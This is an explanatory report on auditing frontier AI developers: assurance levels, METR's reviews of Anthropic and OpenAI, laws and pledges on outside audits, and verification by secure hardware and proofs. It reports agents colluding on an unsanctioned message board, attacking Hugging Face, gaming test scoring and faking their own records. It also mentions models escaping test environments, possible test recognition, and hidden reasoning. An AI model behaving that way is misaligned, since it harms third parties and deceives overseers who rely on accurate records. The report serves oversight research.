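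| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; some access to model internals, logs, incident records and staff across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of results, practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to models, training data and decisions | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
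| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; short-notice inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a developer claims that it tested its latest model before release and found no serious ability to carry out cyberattacks. AAL-1 auditors would run their own tests for a few weeks, read some of the developer's documents and talk to key staff. They would mostly take the developer's word for how it trained the model and what else it runs.

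At AAL-2, auditors would also repeat some of the developer's tests and read its logs. If the developer had run a test 20 times and reported only the five lowest scores, the auditors could find the other 15. They would also check that customers were getting the model the auditors had tested.

AAL-3 auditors could investigate anything that worried them, and would try to trace how the developer used all of its computing power. A developer with 50,000 chips has 1.5 million chip-days in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 1.35 million, the missing 150,000 are enough to run 5,000 chips all month. The gap might come from poor record-keeping or a hidden training run, and the auditors would have the authority to find out which.

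AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the developer will cheat if it can. Several audit teams would work independently, inspect sites without warning and use evidence from the hardware itself. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. But an employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, so it is very hard to be sure that auditors have seen everything that matters.

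"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It acknowledges that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other professions' standards.

The costs and dates in the table are guesses from January 2026. Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume large investments soon. A later case suggests that the cost estimates may be too low for complicated work. METR's investigation of a single incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 of free computing credits in six days. That amount excludes staff costs, yet it falls within the range for an entire AAL-1 audit. However, the incident was unusually large.

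AAL-2 was expected to become feasible by now. In its 2026 work, METR had some of the access that AAL-2 requires, such as unredacted records and conversations with staff, but the engagements described below were much narrower than an AAL-2 audit of a company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had examined whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage that later contributed to a catastrophe, for instance by hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of future models. It judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible.

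METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review that ran from August to October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it and samples of test data. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide relevant abilities. It asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

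Auditors often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If developers penalise a model in training for writing down bad plans, it may learn to leave them out and still act on them, so a harmless-looking chain of thought becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic first told METR that there had been negligible training pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report, correcting a mistake that testers using the public version of Claude could not have found.

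METR had no direct way to check Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but interviewed only one volunteer before publishing, a very small sample. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with some of the reasoning, especially the claim that the model could not hide bad intentions without leaving clear signs. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

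METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, with more reservations. It found that several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. Anthropic's tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected that the model might recognise tests and behave better in them. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an auditor deciding before a release doesn't have.

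A third review, METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, dealt with the risk from AI that automates research and development. It also drew on evidence from METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report. For that review, Anthropic had let METR read five passages omitted from the public version and had answered more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews and listed the differences, so readers can see which version of the evidence it was judging. It promised another update if Anthropic's final text changed in ways that affected its opinion.

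### Reviewing OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a model that anyone can download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI's staff tried to retrain it to help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, to see whether criminals could do the same. Repeating this work would have taken a lot of resources, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI treats a model as especially dangerous under its policy.

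OpenAI limited the review to recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask whether releasing the model was a good idea. The reviewers saw a draft paper, details of the training data and transcripts from tests of a different OpenAI model.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent. For example, OpenAI reran a biology test after fixing problems that had inflated scores. It only partly addressed the sixth, a request to explain what counts as High capability. OpenAI told METR it had set thresholds in advance but wouldn't share them or the reasons for them.

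METR could help OpenAI measure the model's abilities more accurately but couldn't say whether the limit was strict. An auditor can't verify a claim that a model is "below the threshold" without knowing the threshold. For example, a model that scored 55 on a test would count as dangerous under a limit of 50 but not under a limit of 60.

Rival developers can also assess each other. Brundage and colleagues list OpenAI and Anthropic's assessments of each other's systems among the promising recent developments. A rival employs people who know how these models fail, but it gains if customers lose confidence in a competitor. It might also go easy on a competitor that will soon assess its own models. These assessments are useful, but they are a poor substitute for an audit by someone with no stake in the market.

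### What METR could learn about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

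Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored so that they could pass tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

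The choice of records strongly affected what METR could conclude. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample can show how an attack worked but exaggerates how many agents took part. After METR pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI supplied a second, partly overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. To check whether this set was nearly complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

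The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, faking part of the record of what they did in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better ones. Auditors of AI now have to consider that the AI itself might falsify records, a risk that accountants have always had to consider with a client's staff.

Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had taken part in the incident, although Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at only about 5%. METR found that the model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of events. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR didn't catch the model lying but doubted that it would have noticed a lie.

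An internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident, so METR couldn't test whether it would behave the same way under other instructions.

The agreement with OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat. It also set an end date of 13 July, although the agents' compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after that. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen that account beforehand, so its investigation doesn't confirm it.

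A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI would probably care most about the excluded questions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to cover how the behaviour arose from training. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them.

### Who decides what auditors can see and publish

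In each of these cases the developer could have refused access, which gave it a strong position in negotiating terms with METR. It could also influence what METR published.

| Review | The developer's power over the text | Effect on the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 risk report | Review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss methods | Review and approval, under a non-disclosure agreement | METR removed a reference to differences between a draft paper and the published one |
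| Hugging Face break-in | Redaction of any non-public information, apart from the broad scope and terms | OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures |

A developer may have the right to redact a report but not to change its conclusions. METR said that it had kept its conclusions in all three cases. In the Hugging Face report, it also said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the report. But readers have to trust METR on this, since they can't see what is missing.

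Anthropic's 2025 report shows a better way to handle confidential information. METR read both the redacted and unredacted versions, then told the public what kinds of information Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons. Anthropic marked each redaction, so readers could see that it hadn't removed anything else without saying so.

Auditors also face a less visible pressure, because they hope to be invited back. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this concern had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR doesn't accept payment for such work and is funded by donations, but it still depends on developers for access and free credits.

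Some readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought OpenAI had too much control. One objected to the small team and narrow questions. Another argued that the report should not be called independent because OpenAI could redact it and refuse future access. This reader wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. A third pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data. The critics are right that OpenAI held the power, but the findings were considerably stronger because it was willing to supply more records.

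Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for the least demanding auditor. The developer's board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes about redactions. If a developer refused access without a good reason, auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

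### How much access is worth the risk?

Developers have good reasons to be careful about what they let auditors see. Auditors who work for several developers could accidentally pass on commercial secrets, and privacy and export laws restrict who may see some material. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is also another target for thieves.

Auditors can themselves be hacked. Hackers stole credentials from METR and used about $600,000 worth of AI credits over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. They got in through an app that METR had built with AI, whose login checks were switched off. METR didn't notice the extra usage because it often runs large experiments. Stolen credits are far less serious than stolen weights, but a developer could reasonably ask whether METR would notice someone copying a model.

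METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for protecting developers' secrets. At the strictest level, only a small group inside METR has access. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as the Hugging Face team did, so that sensitive files never leave. Or they can test a model in a secure computing environment that prevents them from copying it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Such an environment should also keep the auditors' tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its model to pass them.

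Without deep access to a model, auditors may reach the wrong conclusion. A model that refuses a dangerous request may be unable to help, or its safeguards may have stopped it. To find out what would happen if those safeguards failed, auditors need a version without them. Some models may also deliberately do badly in tests, and auditors are more likely to detect this if they can examine a model's internal workings.

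Much of the evidence useful to auditors is less risky to share than the model's weights. METR learned about the training pressure on Claude by asking a follow-up question, and it could have judged OpenAI's limits for gpt-oss from a short document. Developers could therefore start by giving auditors their test logs, incident records and thresholds, and letting them choose which staff to interview. Auditors who need to study the weights could do so on the developer's machines.

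## Laws and pledges that call for audits of frontier developers

METR could review Anthropic's and OpenAI's work only because the companies allowed it. In September 2026, six American companies promised the White House that they would routinely use outside assessors. California, New York and the EU have also written rules on outside assessment, though the two American laws do not require it.

### The White House Accord

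President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord isn't limited to future systems. Later announcements list SpaceX instead of xAI, which it bought in early 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the signatories.

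The text is only two pages long, and the American Presidency Project keeps a copy. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
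2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a developer's control is an alarm that goes off whenever an agent in a safety test connects to the internet. The internal team checks that somebody responds each time. The outside auditor compares the alarm's log with the network's records, and may set off the alarm without warning to see how staff respond. If staff ignored 12 of last quarter's 60 alarms, the board committee hears about it and asks why.

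The example resembles incidents that developers had already reported. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

### The dates agreed in December

The Accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

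| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its safety team, engaged an outside auditor and published a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, convened the board committee to check compliance with the Accord |

The board meeting is only an aim, even though it is probably the easiest item on the list to arrange.

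Each company has to hire an auditor by the end of December but doesn't need minimum standards for its controls until a month later. An auditor who signs a contract on 30 December may therefore agree to a scope and a fee before knowing the criteria. A sensible contract would let the auditor widen the scope once the standards exist.

The White House also described the auditor's job differently in December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies promised to set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the Accord, the company does the monitoring, and the auditor assesses whether it does so well. An auditor who helped with the monitoring would have to judge their own work. The December wording may be loose, but a company could use it to justify hiring a contractor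 only to monitor its models.

### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A firm could even help design a developer's controls and then give a favourable opinion on them. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, published methods and independent reviews of their work. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI audits and would probably meet any such standard, while some of its competitors might not, but her criticism is correct regardless.

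Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Suppose one firm offers to spend three months testing a developer's controls for $600,000, and another offers to interview six managers in a week for $60,000. Either would count as an external auditor under the Accord. If the developer announces that it has hired an external auditor, its customers can't tell from the announcement which kind it chose, so the careful firm will struggle to justify its price.

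The Accord also doesn't set a date for finishing an audit. A company that hires an auditor on 31 December will meet the deadline even if it receives the first report in 2029. By then it will have replaced the models it was selling when it signed the contract, probably several times.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company has no duty to publish the report or a summary. If the auditor finds that a fifth of the alarms went unanswered, the public may never know. Customers might see only a statement that the company "completed an independent assessment under the White House Accord", which would be true whatever the assessment found.

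Breaking the promise carries no penalty either. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A developer could, for instance, keep its internal models out of the audit.

General law fills a little of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely claims to have an independent auditor would risk a lawsuit. The board committee may matter more, because Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets shareholders sue directors who knowingly ignore signs of serious wrongdoing. The directors can no longer claim ignorance once an auditor has told the committee in writing that a control doesn't work.

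The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. A legislature that wanted to do so would still have to make most of the difficult decisions.

### California and New York left out mandatory audits

In 2024, two years before the Accord, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

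The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. A draft from summer 2025 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and their protections against those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved.

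Suppose one developer states in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before release, while another states that it will consult outside experts "where appropriate". Both have described their approach. If both then release a model without outside testing, only the first has clearly broken its framework, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Specific promises therefore expose a developer to a greater risk of fines, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to take them out.

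The law makes it harder for developers to exaggerate, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. They must also disclose the involvement of outside evaluators, so researchers can compare companies and ask why one used four evaluators and another none. But the $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face these duties, so a developer would probably worry more about bad publicity.

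An early version of New York's RAISE Act required annual outside audits, but the final law does not. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office to oversee developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. That office could eventually develop the expertise to judge an outside evaluator's report, though the law doesn't require developers to commission one.

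Defenders of these compromises can point out that an audit duty needs auditors and criteria. In 2025, few organisations could examine a frontier developer in depth, and a legal duty might have produced many shallow reports, as New York City's hiring law did. The 2030 start date in the draft of SB 53 was a reasonable answer, because it would have given auditors more than four years to prepare. Dropping the duty removed much of their reason to prepare.

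### Federal proposals

Congress could override these laws. According to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the White House's policy framework proposes pre-empting state AI laws without creating new regulators. The framework has not become law. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill mentioned earlier, would stop states from imposing new third-party audit requirements on developers. If it passed without replacing those requirements, developers' voluntary promises would matter more.

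OpenAI has proposed a federal law under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, would evaluate models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out two weaknesses: CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead without waiting for the result. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's budget. If CAISI had enough staff to evaluate three models a month and received five, two could be released without a finished evaluation, even if every company obeyed the law.

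The proposal also uses "severe risk" in its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions without defining it. The Institute for Security and Technology compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. But a government evaluator, unlike the auditors that companies will hire under the Accord, would not depend on the developer for its next contract.

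### External evaluation under the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful ones, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must evaluate them and reduce those risks, but the Act doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

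The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Providers can sign it to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories promise that both their own staff and independent external evaluators will test such a model for four main risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evaluators must know the risk they are testing for, have experience testing models and be able to protect confidential information. The provider must give them enough access, information and time to do the work.

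The provider can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through a full assessment. A smaller and cheaper version of last year's model might qualify, but a more capable successor normally wouldn't. The second is when the provider looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

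The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a provider may deter good ones by offering low pay, two weeks' access and a contract that forbids them from publishing anything. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, would therefore need to check the terms of the call for evaluators as well as whether the provider made one.

Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give independent researchers free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, so that the researchers can keep looking for risks. This partly addresses the problem of test results going out of date. Providers still choose which applicants to admit, but they must publish their selection criteria.

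Any reports by external evaluators go to the AI Office as part of a longer report on the model. If no external evaluators were involved, the provider has to justify that. The public sees at most a summary, from which the provider can leave out sensitive details. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the provider sets its own limits on what is acceptable, so an evaluator can measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack without deciding whether that is too much.

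OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these terms, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show the Commission in some other way that it does. Signing is voluntary, and skipping an external evaluation isn't automatically a breach of the law. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the Act up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it and demand access for them, and the developer has no say in who examines its model.

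### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want the government to license the auditors and leave the detailed rules to them. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield described such a system, called "regulatory markets", in 2019. The government sets the outcome, private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving it, and companies choose their regulator. The government supervises the private regulators and can take away their licences.

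California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have put a version of this into law. The bill called the private bodies "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". Later proposals call them independent verification organisations. Under the bill:

1. An organisation would apply to the attorney general with a plan for how it would assess developers, monitor them and deal with those that fell short.
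2. The attorney general would license it if the plan was good enough to reduce serious risks.
3. A developer could choose to apply to any licensed organisation for certification.
4. The organisation would keep checking the developer and withdraw the certificate if it stopped meeting the requirements.
5. The attorney general could revoke the organisation's licence, for example because it had lost its independence or its methods were out of date.

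Developers could choose whether to take part. As an incentive, certification would give them an affirmative defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by their AI.

Supporters argue that having licensed organisations test AI suits a fast-moving technology, because such an organisation could change its tests in a week, while a legislature might take two years to amend a statute. Juries have to decide years after an accident whether a developer was careful, often with little to compare it with. A developer that knows in advance what counts as careful can spend money on safety measures instead of guessing what a court will want. Without some reward, the developers that most need checking would be the least likely to volunteer.

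Opponents reply that the protection would apply exactly when the verifier had missed something. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and can get certified for $5 million. If the certificate blocks nearly all successful claims, the developer saves about $45 million a year, and the people its product injures lose about $50 million in compensation. The developer also loses much of its financial reason to fix a danger that the verifier hasn't noticed, even if its own engineers have. Because developers choose their verifier, the organisation with the easiest tests would attract the most clients until the attorney general stepped in.

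A weaker form of protection is a rebuttable presumption, in which the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proves otherwise. This may change less than it appears to, because in an ordinary negligence case the injured person already has to prove that the developer was careless. The presumption would matter mainly if judges or juries treated the certificate as strong evidence, or if it applied to claims where carelessness is not the issue, such as some claims over defective products.

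The arguments for narrow protection seem stronger. It could apply only to the risks and model version that the verifier examined, and end if the developer had withheld evidence. A developer certified for its defences against cyberattacks would get no help in a lawsuit about a chatbot's medical advice. It would also have a reason to tell the verifier everything, since it could lose the protection later if it hid anything. The Accord gives companies no comparable reason to be open with their auditors.

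SB 813 stalled in the state senate in 2025. Supporters still promote the idea, but they have yet to persuade legislators that a regulator could supervise the verifiers well enough to justify limiting injured people's rights.

### The terms side by side

| Regime | Trigger | Auditor | Criteria | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signing it | An external auditor or evaluator, chosen by the company | The company's own controls; minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | None required | None |
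| California, SB 53 | Over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | None required | The company's own framework | The framework, and how far outsiders were involved | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | Close to California's | None required | The company's own framework | Similar to California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Signing it, for a model with systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Four main risks; the provider decides what is acceptable | Reports to the AI Office; at most a summary for the public | None for breaking the Code alone; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the Act |
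| SB 813 (proposed) | Applying for certification | A licensed private organisation, chosen by the developer | The organisation's approved plan | Annual reports by the organisation | Loss of the certificate and its legal protection |

A developer could use one evaluation under several of these laws and pledges. Suppose OpenAI releases a more capable model in March 2027 and hires a laboratory to test whether the model helps with cyberattacks. The laboratory's report could go to the EU's AI Office under the Code, and OpenAI could mention the laboratory's involvement in the report that California requires. But the test alone would not satisfy the Accord, because it wouldn't show whether OpenAI's alarms work or whether anyone responds to them.

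## Proof by cryptography and secure hardware

An audit report can name the exact model that the auditors tested, but a customer who sends a question over the internet gets back only text. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) points out that the customer can't tell which model wrote the text, or whether the provider compressed the model more than advertised or cut the answer short. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so providers have a reason to switch. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service, which passes requests on to models, could secretly substitute a different model to save money.

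Suppose an auditor tests the CV-screening company's ranking model in March and finds no bias. In September applications double, and the company sends half of them to a smaller model. The report is still right about the March model, but employers cannot tell that the company no longer uses it for half their applicants.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An auditor can therefore publish the hash of a model without revealing the model.

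A digital signature uses two matching keys. The owner signs a message with a secret key, and anyone can use the public key to check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

These tools aren't enough by themselves, because the CV-screening company could run the small model and send employers a signed message containing the large model's hash. The hash has to come from something the company can't tamper with.

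### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The hardware holds a secret signing key that the manufacturer vouches for. Remote attestation, the cryptographic kind of attestation, lets someone elsewhere check what the environment is running:

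1. The hardware hashes the firmware and the program that it loads.
2. The program loads the model and hashes that too.
3. The hardware signs the hashes, together with a public key that the program has just created.
4. The employer's software checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key.
5. It compares the hashes with the ones that the auditor published. If they match, it encrypts the CV with the program's key and sends it.

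Only the program inside the environment can decrypt the CV, so the company can't divert it to another machine.

A program written to report one model's hash but answer with a different model would still get a valid signature. Someone independent therefore has to read the program's source code and confirm that it produces the published hash.

### A safety test inside the hardware

Developers don't want to hand their models to auditors, and auditors don't want developers to see the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model in a secure hardware environment without either side seeing the other's files. Each side checks the environment's attestation, then encrypts its files and uploads them. The program inside runs the test and releases only the overall score. The hardware signs a message linking the score to the hashes of the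 model, the test code and the questions, and the program publishes this message in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, the environment loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues tested this on Amazon's servers with a version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with the graphics chip, so it leaves out the cost of the secure environment. They expect the overhead to fall to as little as five times on graphics chips that support secure environments.

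They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while a less compressed version on the graphics chip scored 58.9%. Their design lets a developer audit the compressed version and sell the full one, with signed evidence that the compressed version was made from the full one. That evidence doesn't show that the two behave alike, so a buyer should ask for a test of the version it will use.

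### Trusting the chip

With remote attestation, customers have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the AI company. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that they rely on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects of its work. Researchers have published attacks on several manufacturers' secure environments. Some infer secrets from these side effects, and others interfere with the environment while it runs. Manufacturers can fix some of these faults, and customers can then reject attestations from machines still running the old firmware.

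Physical access is a harder problem. Nvidia's description of its H100 chip's protection excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That exclusion may be acceptable to a company that rents a server and worries about hackers, but it is less reassuring when the AI developer under suspicion owns the building and can have months of unsupervised access to the chips.

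Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a reader can choose which manufacturer to trust. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then expose the model and the test questions.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For AI, the statement might be that a model with a certain hash produced a certain answer to a certain question. The proof relies on mathematics, so it works even if the company controls the hardware.

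The prover turns the model's calculation into equations and commits to all the numbers in them, which it then can't change. Checking every equation would take too long, so the prover combines them into polynomials and the checker compares these at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the checker picks one of a trillion points at random, a false claim has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

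*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show how well a secret model did on a public test. The developer proves that the model produced each answer and publishes the proofs with the model's hash. A customer can later challenge the developer to prove that the same model produced a particular answer.

The method was far too slow for large models. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, generating a proof for one token took 2,781 seconds, so a test with 10,000 one-token answers would have taken 322 days on one machine. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

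### Proofs for large models

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, November 2025) adapts DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, for zero-knowledge proofs, but reports proving times for only parts of the model. Proving just one of the many matrix multiplications needed for an answer took 204,138 seconds, more than two days.

A year later, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves the output of a 400-billion-parameter model while hiding its weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. According to Solberg, FlashProve can process about 111 tokens a second on one chip, but by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. If a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes verification.

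Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including where the reply ends. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens still took 41 to 50 times as long as producing them. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models and for auditors.

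These costs are low enough for spot checks. If the CV-screening company used an open model of this size and needed 4,096 tokens for each of its 500,000 applications a year, proving every result would cost $32,000. An auditor could instead have 5,000 results proved for $320, choosing them at random after the company had recorded all its answers. If the company had used a different model for one application in 1,000, the auditor would have less than a 1% chance of missing every case.

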